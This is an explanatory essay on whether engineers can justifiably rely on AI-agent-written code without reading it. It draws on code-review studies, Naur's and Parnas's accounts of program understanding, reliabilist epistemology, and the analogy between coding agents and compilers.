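# Understanding AI-built systems through intent, evidence and behaviour without reading the code

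## Code review and why engineers now read less of what they ship

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before the team accepts it. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice from the formal, in-person inspections of the 1970s, through pair programming in the 1990s and 2000s, to the asynchronous, tool-supported discussion that is common now. In all of these forms, one person wrote the code and another read it, so writing and reading grew at roughly the same pace. But a coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs programs and repeats until a task seems done, can produce changes faster than people can read them. Many engineers now accept a change because they know its purpose, have some evidence that it works, and see the system behaving properly. How far these reasons can replace reading depends partly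 on what engineers gained from reading.

### A change of one line

Suppose an online shop accepts returns within thirty days of delivery, and a customer complains that the site turned down a return on the thirtieth day. Someone, a person or a coding agent, proposes a fix:

```diff
- return days_since_delivery(order) < RETURN_WINDOW
+ return days_since_delivery(order) <= RETURN_WINDOW
```

The proposal reaches the reviewer as a pull request, a page that shows the removed line, the added line and a short description of the purpose. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same arrangement at Meta, where engineers call the proposal a diff and attach a plan for testing it. The shop's pull request also contains a new test, which creates an order delivered thirty days ago and checks that the site accepts the return, and a note that all the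 automatic tests passed. The reviewer can comment, ask for changes or approve. After approval, the author merges the change (adds it to the shared code) and the shop ships it to customers. If the change causes trouble, someone reverts it (takes it out again).

The *implementation* is the code, configuration and dependencies that make a system do what it does. In the shop, it includes the line above, the file that sets `RETURN_WINDOW` to thirty, and the date library (code from outside the company) that `days_since_delivery` relies on. *Intent* is what the people responsible want the system to do, whether or not anyone has written it down. A *specification* is a written statement of intent, in ordinary language or in a form a machine can check. "Customers may return goods up to and including the thirtieth day after delivery" is a specification, but it leaves open whether the first day ends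 an hour after delivery if the parcel arrives at eleven at night. The owners may have a firm view on that, or they may never have thought about it. *Behaviour* is what anyone can observe from outside, such as the page that accepts or refuses the return, the money that goes back, the time it takes and the occasional crash. *Evidence* is any result offered as a reason to believe that the system meets its specification, such as the passing test or a month of production records without a wrongful refusal.

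Unlike an outside observer, a reviewer with the source open can follow `days_since_delivery` to its definition and see that it counts midnights rather than 24-hour periods. She then knows how the shop will treat every late-night delivery, including those nobody thought to test. But she can't tell from the code whether counting midnights is right, so she has to ask the author.

### What reading delivers

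*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird, 2013) compares what developers at Microsoft hoped to get from code review with what they got. Developers named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing, but only 14% of the 570 review comments the researchers classified concerned defects. Comments on how to improve code that already worked were more common.

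The 14% is a share of review comments, so it doesn't measure how well reviewers catch bugs. A reviewer who makes six comments about naming and one about a disastrous fault has done a good review, even though only one comment in seven concerns a defect. To calculate a detection rate, someone has to know how many defects the code contained, which usually means planting them or choosing code whose faults are already on record.

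In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven. The average reviewer found between two and three, and more experience did not reliably help. Reading did better, however, in an earlier experiment by Victor Basili and Richard Selby, *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1987). They had 32 professional programmers and 42 advanced students look for faults in four small programs by reading and by two methods of testing. The professionals found more faults by reading than by either kind of testing. But they were using a disciplined reading technique on programs small enough to understand as a whole, and people in both experiments knew they were looking for defects, so everyday review, done between meetings,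 probably does worse.

More recent evidence comes from Meta, which runs a system that approves low-risk changes automatically. Adams and colleagues report that domain experts went through the production incidents in their comparison and deemed none "to have been detected by a human reviewer". The wording is loose, but it presumably means that a human reviewer would not have caught them either. This is thin evidence about review in general, because the system had already picked out the changes that looked safe and the authors work for Meta.

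Reading code finds some defects and misses many, but it also has benefits that a substitute would not provide just by finding the same bugs. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) lists knowledge transfer, training for newcomers, awareness of colleagues' work, and governance. It also cites studies of code archives that link participation in review to better software later. Adams and colleagues report that engineers at Meta take more care when writing code because they expect their peers to look at it. Review also provides accountability, and some of the developers surveyed by Dorner and colleagues expected people to keep reviewing AI-written code partly to protect their employers from lawsuits.

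### What the source does not contain

Even a careful reviewer of the one-line fix looks at only a small part of the implementation. The line compares a number of days with `RETURN_WINDOW`, which the configuration for one country may set to fourteen. The count of days comes from a third-party library, which may call other third-party libraries, and any of them can change with the next update. A pull request that changes only the comparison doesn't show the configuration or the libraries, so the reviewer has to look for them separately. In Dorner and colleagues' sample, 86% of developers reviewed production code, more than reviewed configuration files or any other kind of material.

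Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how an attacker could hide a secret entrance in a program by altering the compiler, which translates source code into the instructions a computer runs. The altered compiler adds the entrance whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. Whenever it compiles a new version of itself, it builds both behaviours into that version. The attacker can then delete every trace of the trick from the compiler's source code. Anyone who reads the source of either program finds nothing wrong, but the password program that runs still contains the secret entrance. Thompson concluded that no amount of source code scrutiny can protect people who use tools they have no reason to trust.

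Few engineers will ever meet a compiler like that, but everyone who reads code relies on some things they haven't checked. Engineers call everything a check relies on but doesn't verify its *trusted base*. For someone reading application code, this includes the compiler, the operating system, the hardware and usually the libraries. Engineers trust these because of behaviour and evidence: other people have used them for years without disaster. It would be unfair to hold specifications and tests to a standard of complete inspection, because code review has never met that standard.

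### More code, and not many more readers

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, is the broadest study of how code review changes when firms adopt AI agents. It uses data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering work. The data cover 300 million work events and more than 700,000 employees at over 700 firms between 2021 and March 2026, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026). The study compares each firm before and after it adopted two kinds of tool: assistants, which complete code that people mostly write themselves, and agents, which write and submit code from an instruction.

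After firms began using AI agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, but the rate at which firms finished whole features did not change by a statistically significant amount. The extra code was held up in review. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose 49%, from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Reviewers left 35% more comments on each request and sent back nearly twice the share of requests for correction, while the proportion of employees who reviewed code grew by 14%. AI did little of the reviewing. By March 2026, 80% of the firms used some AI review tool, but AI agents took part in only 10.8% of pull requests, according to Infobae.

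These people still read the code but have fallen behind. A firm that brings in agents may reorganise other things in the same months, which weakens the comparison, and Chen and Stratton warn that adoption is recent and that many firms are still working out how to use the tools. But the longer queue, the extra comments and the shift of staff into reviewing all fit with people falling behind on reviews, and it is hard to think of another explanation that would produce all three together.

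The volume rose faster at Meta. Adams and colleagues report that over one year, significant lines per change landed by a person rose by 105.9% and changes per developer rose by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the increase in changes per developer to AI agents. If the two figures apply to the same body of work, each developer now ships about three times as many lines as a year earlier. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has been falling, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Meta responded with the automatic approval system already mentioned, which had landed more than 331,000 changes by the time of the paper.

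*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of what a company does under this pressure. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told his engineers to double their output of merged pull requests within a year, using AI tools with no limit on spending. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Because developers started using AI at different times, the researchers could compare the change in each one's output with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use did not shift (a staggered difference-in-differences design). Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3. Part of that rise reflects company-wide trends, and the researchers' preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.46. The estimate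 is uncertain because developers were not randomly assigned to use AI.

The total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the pool of reviewers 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Review changed accordingly:

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
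| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | about 19% | about 84% |
| It merged | 91% | 85% |

Combining the first row with the growth in volume shows that the number of pull requests reviewed by a person more than doubled, while the number reviewed by nobody grew roughly ninefold. These engineers were reviewing more changes than before, but a smaller share of what they shipped. Even the 68% may overstate how much they read, since an approval without comment looks the same in the record whether the reviewer spent ten minutes reading closely or didn't read the change at all.

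He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, which slightly understates the change, since the share of pull requests that did not merge rose from 9% to 15%. The merge rate is also a weak measure of quality once the people and tools that decide what to merge have changed. Reverts are a better measure, but they capture only problems that someone noticed soon and traced to a particular change. As the researchers acknowledge, their measures miss defects that surface late, production incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. The results offer some support for the view that human review was mostly ceremony, but they give no reason to abandon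 the view that its absence does slow damage.

The company is also an extreme case. AI tools reviewed most of its pull requests, against about one in ten across the firms in Chen and Stratton's data, and the study of the company treats its productivity gains as an upper bound. In open source the trend may run the other way. Agarwal and colleagues examined merged agent-written pull requests in public projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. In mid-2025 over half had received no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for code written by people. But in 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, against 21.5% of those by people, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work. If that developer counts as the author, those changes had no review in the sense defined at the start of this section, and agents' pull requests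 were reviewed less often than people's.

In Dorner and colleagues' survey of 100 developers at five companies, the median developer spent about three hours a week on code review. When asked about the next five years, 47% expected to spend more time on it and 23% expected to spend less. If the number of review requests doubles and a reviewer still spends three hours a week, each request gets half as much time, even though requests are now longer.

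### Why an agent's code is harder to review

The volume of code would matter less if each change had become easier to read. To study what engineers report, Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 public documents, including articles and Reddit threads, and sampled 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. A language model labelled the passages, and the researchers built a causal theory from the labels, largely by hand. The theory describes what practitioners believe about review, but the study didn't measure any of the effects. The researchers also warn that keen early adopters and companies with something to sell are over-represented.

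The complaint most relevant to intent is that reviewers have nobody to ask what the code was for. When a colleague writes `days_since_delivery`, the reviewer can ask whether he meant to count midnights rather than hours. It is useful to learn either that the legal department insisted on it or that he hadn't thought about it. When an agent wrote the function from the instruction "accept returns within thirty days", no person chose between midnights and hours. Practitioners say that review then takes longer, because the reviewer has to reconstruct a purpose before she can check the code against it. They also say that review catches less even at full effort, because the standard of correctness is missing, and that the work is dispiriting.

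Engineers have always maintained code whose authors have left the company or forgotten their reasons, but somebody could still explain them when the code was reviewed. When an agent writes the code, the person who instructed it wanted something, but the reasons for everything the instruction left open may be missing from the first day. The reviewer can ask the agent to explain itself, but still has to decide whether to believe the explanation.

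Practitioners also say that AI-written code looks too good. Reviewers who have learned to treat untidiness as a warning relax when they see tidy, idiomatic code. "Plausible violations are harder to catch than obvious ones", one of them wrote. Others say they read an agent's code with more suspicion than a colleague's, which takes longer but catches more problems. Another worry is that a team that skims code will understand its system less and review later changes less well, because reading is one of the ways engineers learn their own system. Several writers in the field use the term *cognitive debt* for the resulting gap between what people understand of a system and what they need to understand to work on it.

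At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also drew about 9% more human comments, but no extra rounds of revision. This looks like extra effort by reviewers, but developers may also have given the AI more complicated jobs, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

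### The question and the answers on offer

Engineers ask whether they "still need to read the code", but they can answer this only for a particular system and a particular decision to ship, modify or depend on it. For each decision, the question is whether a statement of intent, together with evidence and observed behaviour, can give the people responsible as much justified confidence as reading the implementation would, and what stays hidden where it can't.

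The documents that Agarwal and colleagues collected contain most of the current answers to how people should review code. Some engineers think people must keep reading every line, and more warily than before. Others think human review is obsolete and that AI reviewers, or the agent's own checks on its work, can take over; a few teams forbid people to review code at all. Many would keep human judgement but have engineers examine the purpose and overall design of a change instead of each line, a role one writer described as "You are now an auditor". And many would require human approval only for changes that affect something important and use automatic checks for the rest, which is roughly what Meta does.

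These camps disagree mostly about facts. Giving up human review makes sense if tests and automatic reviewers catch the faults that matter, including those that don't show in ordinary use. Reviewing only purpose and design is enough if someone has written down the full purpose, including the edge cases, and the code follows it. Rationing review requires a way to tell that a change is dangerous before anyone has read it. Insisting that engineers read every line assumes that a tired person with three hours a week and twice as many pull requests can still review them usefully.

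## Understanding a system and having good reason to rely on it

Understanding a system is different from having good reason to rely on it. The manager of the online shop can't read code and doesn't understand how the returns system works, but she has good reason to rely on it every day because it has handled thousands of returns, customers seldom complain, and engineers fix it when they do. An engineer who joined last month may have read the whole system and be able to say exactly how it treats a late-night delivery, but not trust it because he has found so many mistakes.

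"Do we still need to read the code?" conflates understanding a system with having good reason to rely on it. Understanding concerns what a person can work out about the system, while reliance concerns whether she has good enough reason to believe it will do its job. That reason may come from somewhere other than her own understanding of how the system works.

### Three abilities

The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. Kuorikoski (2009) writes in *Simulation and the Sense of Understanding* that people who assess computer simulations often mistake this feeling for understanding itself. The philosophy of explanation offers a stricter test. Woodward (1997) argues in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* that something is an explanation if and only if it answers a range of questions about what would have happened if things had been different.

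His main example is the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. From Coulomb's law a physicist can derive the strength of the field:

$$E = \frac{1}{2\pi\varepsilon_0}\,\frac{\lambda}{r}$$

Here λ is the charge per unit length, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. The derivation shows that the measured field was to be expected, that doubling the charge would double the field and that doubling the distance would halve it. The physicist can use the same method to work out the field for a sphere or a coil. She also learns which details don't affect the field, for example whether the wire is copper or iron.

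A successful prediction can fail this test. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but nobody can start a storm by turning the needle, because the needle and the storm both depend on air pressure. Woodward therefore counts only what would happen under an *intervention*, a change to one thing that can affect the outcome only through that thing. Suppose the shop's records show that it mostly refuses returns on orders paid for by gift card. A support worker could use this to predict refusals. But if people mostly use gift cards for Christmas presents, which come back late, the shop may be refusing the returns because they are late, not because of how the customer paid. To find out, someone has to place two orders that differ only in payment method, then try to return both.

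In *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, Kuorikoski and Ylikoski argue that a person understands something to the extent that she can make correct what-if inferences about it. On this account, understanding comes in degrees, and other people can check it by asking questions. It can also belong to a group, or to a person together with her tools.

Under the what-if test, a person understands a software system if they can predict what it will do in a case nobody has tried, explain why it failed, and change it without breaking something else.

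Prediction depends least on knowing the implementation. A tester who enters an order delivered thirty days ago, and then the same order delivered one day earlier, is intervening in Woodward's sense, and she learns something about how the result depends on the date. But what she learns holds only over some range. Woodward calls a relationship *invariant* under the interventions that leave it intact. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" may be true, but it isn't invariant under adding a coin, because adding a penny would make it false. A tester who has tried twenty afternoon deliveries has little basis for predicting what happens to a parcel that arrives at eleven at night. She could find out by reading `days_since_delivery`, or from a specification if it covered the case and the code followed it.

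Explaining a failure takes more. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski treat an explanation as the answer to a contrastive question, in this case why the shop refused this return rather than accepting it. An engineer can partly answer that without looking inside the system, by finding that the shop refuses the return if the parcel came at eleven at night and accepts it if the parcel came at noon. Support staff can use that to warn customers, but the engineer still doesn't know what to repair. The function may count days wrongly, the warehouse may record deliveries in another time zone, or the last update to the date library may have changed something. To find out which, someone has to look at those parts of the system, either in the code or through logs and tools that show what happens inside.

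Changing a system safely depends most on knowing the implementation. Woodward (2000) describes explanatory relationships as those that people could in principle use for manipulation and control, and software engineers manipulate their systems all the time. Suppose the shop decides to count the days since delivery in 24-hour periods instead of by midnights. The engineer who edits `days_since_delivery` has to know what else uses it. If the warranty page does, her correction to returns may unintentionally lengthen customers' warranties by up to a day. She can find every use in a few seconds by searching the code, but without the code she can only rerun the tests, which will miss the problem if none of them covers warranties.

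The engineer could also hand all three jobs to a coding agent. If understanding can belong to a person together with her tools, perhaps she and the agent understand the system together. But the account requires the inferences to be correct, and if she can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, she is relying on the agent to get them right and needs a reason to do so.

### What the builders know

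Reading the code may not be enough to understand a program either. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argues that the main product of programming is the knowledge the programmers acquire, and that the program's text is secondary. He calls this knowledge a *theory*, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. Someone who has a theory of an activity can carry it out and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece of it corresponds to and why each piece is as it is. They can also see how a requested change resembles what the program already does.

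Naur's evidence comes from cases that he knew himself or heard about from people involved. In one, group A had written a compiler for a programming language, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on another computer. B had the annotated program, long written discussions of the design and A's personal advice. Several times, B proposed patches that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation, and that would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. A's members spotted the trouble instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Later, other programmers took over B's compiler without A's guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but miscellaneous additions had made it useless.

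Naur also argues that better documentation would not have helped. To fit a new demand into an old program, a programmer has to see that two situations in the world are alike in the way that matters. Naur thinks this can't be reduced to rules, any more than recognising a face or a tune can. He concludes that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if it still runs and produces useful results. He calls reviving it from documents alone "strictly impossible", and thinks a new team would usually do better to discard the program text and solve the problem afresh.

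The compiler case is good evidence that able, motivated people can read everything and still miss the point of a design, but Naur's "strictly impossible" goes well beyond that evidence. Naur later describes revival as costly and likely to produce a theory that differs from the original, which suggests he means that nobody can recover exactly the same theory. A new team only needs a theory good enough to predict, explain and change the program. Group A also passed on its insight by commenting on group B's proposals, so much of that insight could be put into words once somebody raised the right question. The problem with documents is that their writers have to guess those questions in advance.

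Naur's dead program is a system that people can rely on but nobody understands. Its users may notice nothing until they ask for a change. Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, saw this happen to a team of students building a product over one semester. By the seventh or eighth week, they could no longer make simple changes without breaking something unexpected. They blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together. Storey tells the story as a warning about AI-written code, but the same thing could happen to any team that works in a hurry.

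When an agent writes the program, there may never have been a person who held the theory. Whether the agent holds it depends on what counts as holding a theory. Naur ties theories to human beings, but he judges whether someone has one by what they can do, such as answer questions about the program, and an agent that has just written a program can often do that. In a new session, the agent usually has to work from the code and whatever notes it saved, like group B but without a group A to correct it.

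### What an interface hides

By contrast, David Parnas argues in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) that most programmers don't need to know how most of a well-designed system works. His example is a small program that takes a list of lines, makes every version of each line that results from moving words from the front to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order. He divides the program into modules in two ways.

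The conventional design has a module for each processing step: input, shifting, alphabetising and output. The modules share tables in the computer's memory, so each depends on how the others arrange those tables. In Parnas's alternative, each module hides one design decision from the rest. Only the line-storage module depends on how the program stores characters. Any other module that needs the third character of a word calls a function that returns it. A module's *interface* is the list of functions that other modules can call, with what each accepts and returns.

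Parnas then considers what would happen if the programmers changed their minds. If they stopped keeping all the lines in memory, or packed the characters differently, they would have to alter every module of the conventional design but only one module of the alternative. To understand the output module in the conventional design, a reader also has to know something about the input, the shifter and the alphabetiser. Parnas believes his alternative avoids this, though he calls that a subjective judgement.

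He also points out that the two designs could yield the same running program. In that case, no test or production record could show which design the team had. A team that accepts agents' work based on its behaviour therefore won't find out whether the system is easy or extremely hard to change until it needs a change.

If Parnas is right, an engineer can often predict and modify a system from its interfaces plus the inside of one module. Naur's example of group B suggests a limit. The compiler was well structured, and its documentation explained the structure at length, but group B still tried to build around it. A programmer can learn from an interface how to use a module, but not why the boundary is where it is or whether a new demand belongs inside it. Parnas drew his boundaries by judging which decisions were likely to change, and that judgement is part of what Naur calls the theory.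 Even Parnas saw only with hindsight that he had ruled out some designs by specifying the order in which the shifted lines appear, which the other modules didn't need.

The two arguments are compatible when the designers foresaw a change and conflict when they didn't. In the shop, `days_since_delivery` hides how it counts days. That is convenient for people writing other parts of the site, until a customer's refund depends on whether the function counts midnights. Suppose the shop then decides that when an order arrives in several parcels, the thirty days start when the last one arrives. If every interface in the system assumes one delivery date per order, nobody can make this change within a single module. The work will go much better if someone remembers why the shop chose one date.

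### Reliance on a process that nobody can follow

The manager's situation is what the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls epistemic opacity. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if she does not then know all the elements that bear on whether its result is right. It is *essentially* opaque to her if human limits make it impossible for her to know them all. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) restates this in terms of justification. To escape opacity, a person would need access to every step that justifies the result and the ability to survey those steps, meaning to check them in a finite time. Someone who knows a processor's circuits thoroughly and writes a program that prints "hello world" can do this, but no human being can do it for most scientific computing.

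By this standard almost every program is opaque to almost everyone, so knowing that a system is opaque is little help in judging how risky it is. The more useful part of the definition is its reference to a particular person at a particular time. Humphreys traced the opacity of simulations to their speed. A computation slowed down enough for a human to examine each step would be transparent but useless. Agent-written code has a milder form of the problem. An engineer can read any ordinary function, but a reviewer with three hours a week can't read them all. She can still make any part she chooses transparent by spending some hours on it.

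Julian Newman objects that opacity is a symptom of poor engineering, since well-structured software lets people find and correct errors. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering also produces opacity, because programmers deliberately hide details from one another. Parnas's example supports both sides. His modules reduce how much a reader has to survey to answer a given question by giving her good reason not to look at the rest.

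If people had to survey every step before they could justifiably believe a result, nobody could justifiably believe a weather forecast. Durán and Formanek avoid this with a theory they call *computational reliabilism*. It adapts the process reliabilism of Alvin Goldman, who held in 1979 that what justifies a belief is the reliability of the process that produced it. Their version runs roughly as follows:

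> If S's belief that p at time t results from m, and m is a reliable computer simulation, then S is justified in believing p at t.

S is a person, p is a claim about the simulation's results, and "reliable" means that m tends to produce true beliefs. In the shop, m would be the returns system and p might be "this customer is owed a refund". Goldman compared a reliable process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next will be good, but a lucky cup from a bad machine doesn't.

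Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek require the believer to have reasons to think that the process is reliable, because scientists have to defend their methods. They describe four sources of such reasons. *Verification and validation* check that the program computes what its designers specified and that the results match measurements of the world. *Robustness analysis* compares differently built models to see whether they agree. For example, Marco Ajelli and colleagues modelled an epidemic in Italy with one simulation that followed individual people and another that linked whole populations by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the population model predicted that 5–10% more people would be infected, a difference the researchers traced to its assumption that people mix evenly. The other two sources are a technique's *history* of successes and failures and the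 *knowledge of experts*, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak on its own because experts can be idiosyncratic. Durán and Formanek offer no way to measure how much reliability each source confers.

All four apply to the shop, where engineers can test the system against the returns policy, compare it with a second version written independently, consult the production record and ask colleagues who know it well. The manager can benefit from all this without reading the code, but some of the work may require someone else to read it. Durán and Formanek's verification includes checking that programmers have implemented the algorithms correctly, and their experts include the people who know how the program works. The theory explains how one person can justifiably rely on a system she hasn't examined, but it doesn't show that a system nobody had examined would be reliable.

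### Objections to judging by reliability

The reasons for thinking a process reliable come from other processes, which may also be unreliable. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated can't be relied on if its starting positions come from a faulty random-number generator. Durán and Formanek therefore ask for a chain of reliable processes, but admit that they can't say where it ends. Engineers end the chain at the trusted base for practical reasons, which doesn't answer the philosophical question.

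Reliabilists also have to say which process they mean, which philosophers call the generality problem. The agent's fix to the returns page is an example of "code this agent wrote", "code this agent wrote about dates" and "code this agent wrote that passed the tests". The agent may do well in general but badly with dates. Without a principled way to choose between these descriptions, a team can make the same change look safe or dangerous by choosing which past cases to count.

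Humphreys also objected that the seriousness of errors matters as well as their number. In his view, one sufficiently terrible mistake can be reason to stop calling a process reliable, even if it barely changes the error rate. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) takes the Ariane 5 rocket as its main example. About 37 seconds after its launch in 1996, the rocket veered off course, began to break up and destroyed itself. Its guidance software had tried to convert a 64-bit number representing horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which was too small to hold it. Engineers had reused the module from Ariane 4, where it had worked, without adequately checking it against the new rocket's flight path. If reliability depended only on the number of successes, the module would still have counted as reliable when it failed on Ariane 5.

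Durán defends reliabilism by examining what went wrong with the reasons for trust, which he calls reliability indicators. Some are inadequate because they hold only under certain conditions. For example, a face-recognition system that works well on uncovered faces may fail when everyone starts wearing masks. Others are incorrect, as when researchers who claimed to identify criminals from photographs reported about 95% accuracy but had nothing to connect faces with the causes of crime. Others are missing, as when a system called NarxCare flagged a patient as a possible drug abuser because it counted her pets' prescriptions, which were in her name.

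Durán also distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. If the same terrible error occurs in two independent runs under similar conditions, the cause is probably the algorithm rather than chance. If it doesn't recur, it may have been bad luck with an algorithm that is still reliable. This defence seldom applies to ordinary software, where most faults are systematic and the same input produces the same failure every time. Durán accepts that rerunning isn't always possible, and he treats Ariane 5 as a case of incorrect indicators.

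His analysis explains why trust was misplaced better than it warns people in time. On the morning of the launch, Ariane's engineers could have listed several respectable indicators, but they would have had to think of the missing one themselves. The examples do suggest asking whether conditions have changed since people collected the evidence, as they had for the rocket and the masked faces. They also suggest asking what people have overlooked. In the NarxCare case, nobody seems to have considered that some patients' prescriptions are for a dog. Humphreys's point still matters in practice, despite the defence, because how much evidence people need depends on the worst thing the system could do.

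### Depending on people who know

Most of the manager's reasons for relying on the returns page are second-hand. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that this is normal even in science. He cited a particle physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have supplied all its evidence alone. Hardwig concluded that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence, if they have good reason to believe that an expert has it. In a 1991 paper he added that this involves trusting the expert's character as well as their competence. The expert has to be truthful, careful and aware of the limits of their own knowledge.

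Code review fits this picture. The manager relies on the engineer, who relies on the colleague who read his change, and at some point a person looked at `days_since_delivery` and thought about it. The chain can be long, but it has to reach someone who has the evidence. If an agent writes a change, another agent approves it and the engineer accepts it on that basis, everyone in the company may be relying on knowledge that nobody has. Koskinen sees a similar gap in research in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*. Philosophers have explained scientific knowledge by networks of trust between people, but that account has no good place for the work that opaque AI applications now do.

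A reliabilist can answer that tests and production records are evidence too, and that a person can have this evidence without reading code. That seems right. But then the engineer has to know what the tests cover and what the records would fail to show, and other people will be relying on that knowledge.

### Why programmers trust compilers

Programmers rely on compilers much as the manager relies on programmers. Hardly any programmers ever look at the machine instructions a compiler makes from their source code. Defenders of unread AI code argue that if engineers gave up reading machine code decades ago, they can now give up reading source code and work one level higher. Whether this comparison holds depends on why engineers came to trust compilers.

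The source language has a definition. For C, a widely used language, an international standard sets out what each construct means and which constructs have no guaranteed meaning. The compiler's job is to produce machine instructions that do what the standard allows for that source. The same compiler with the same settings and source will normally produce the same instructions. Very many people use the same few compilers, so somebody is likely to run into a fault and report it. Some specialists read the compiler's code and the instructions it produces, and can investigate the report.

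This trust does not require perfection. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs while avoiding code that the C standard leaves open to more than one meaning. Xuejun Yang and colleagues compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output. When the outputs differed, at least one compiler had to be wrong. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and, worse, silently produced wrong instructions for others.

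All those faults had remained despite years of heavy use. A long track record therefore doesn't show that a system is free of faults, though random programs are strange, and ordinary code seldom contains the combinations that trigger such bugs. CompCert, a compiler whose makers proved by machine that its central stages preserve meaning, did much better. Csmith found some errors in its unproved parts, but about six years of processor time revealed no wrong translations by the proved stages.

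Aviation authorities have formal requirements for this kind of trust. A team must qualify a software tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. DO-330, a standard that the American body RTCA published in 2011, sets out how to do this. The rigour depends on what the tool could do wrong and how dangerous the resulting failure would be. A code generator, for example, can introduce errors into the aircraft's software, so it needs the most demanding of the five qualification levels if a failure of that software could be catastrophic and nobody will check the generated code. Its makers must then specify, design and test it about as rigorously as flight software. The qualification covers a stated version and use.

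Ordinary compilers usually lack this. Teams instead accept the compiled program because they have tested it against its requirements. For the most critical software, they also have to account for any machine instructions that they can't trace back to the source.

### Whether a coding agent is like a compiler

No standard defines what an English instruction means, and nothing in "accept returns within thirty days" shows whether to count the days by midnights or by hours. This also undermines the preservation of meaning, since an agent can't preserve a meaning that the instruction doesn't have. Csmith's method of comparing compilers wouldn't work on agents for the same reason. If two compilers disagree about a valid program, at least one is wrong, but two agents that treat a late-night parcel differently may both have followed the shop's instruction.

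The comparison between coding agents and compilers also fails on repeatability, but this matters less than critics often suppose. An engineer at Mechanical Orchard, a company that uses AI to modernise old mainframe software, points out in a post about the comparison that some compilers are not repeatable either. The ones inside web browsers recompile a program while it runs, and may produce different instructions each time. The engineer argues that people trust compilers because they have worked many times and haven't done anything bad in a long while. That is a fair reply to anyone who rests the whole case on determinism. But the varying instructions from a browser's compiler are all supposed to do the same thing, whereas two runs of a coding agent may produce programs that do different things. A team that keeps its code and edits it faces this problem only when it makes a change, but if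 it discards the code and regenerates it from the instruction, any behaviour that nobody wrote down may change without warning.

Wide use of an agent is better evidence about the agent than about any one program it writes. Millions of people may use the same agent, and their experience is some indication of the general quality of its work, but usually only one company runs the returns page it wrote. The Mechanical Orchard post makes this distinction when discussing Steve Yegge, a programmer who says he has never looked at the 225,000 lines of Beads, his own AI-written tool. The post rates Beads about as trustworthy as most open-source projects, because tens of thousands of people use it every day, and rates code that an AI wrote for one person considerably lower.

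The team decides whether any specialist reads the code. Of the five conditions, this is the easiest to restore, and it is the one people give up when they stop reading the code.

The best defence of the comparison is that a team need not trust the agent at all. Aviation teams use unqualified compilers and verify the output, so a software company could treat its agent as a capable but unqualified tool and put all its effort into checking the product. This avoids the problems of the undefined language and the lack of repeatability, because the team is testing one fixed program. It also explains how people already work with human programmers, whose work is not repeatable either.

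Aviation is an awkward precedent for relying on software without reading its code, though. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires teams to review or analyse the source code as well as test the program, except for less critical software. A qualified code generator can take over some of that work, but only because its makers had to show that it could be relied on. Verification also needs a statement of what the program should do. For a compiler's user, the source code is that statement, and it settles what the machine instructions must do, down to details such as what happens at midnight. An agent's user starts with an incomplete statement and has to write the missing part or discover it by looking at what the agent chose.

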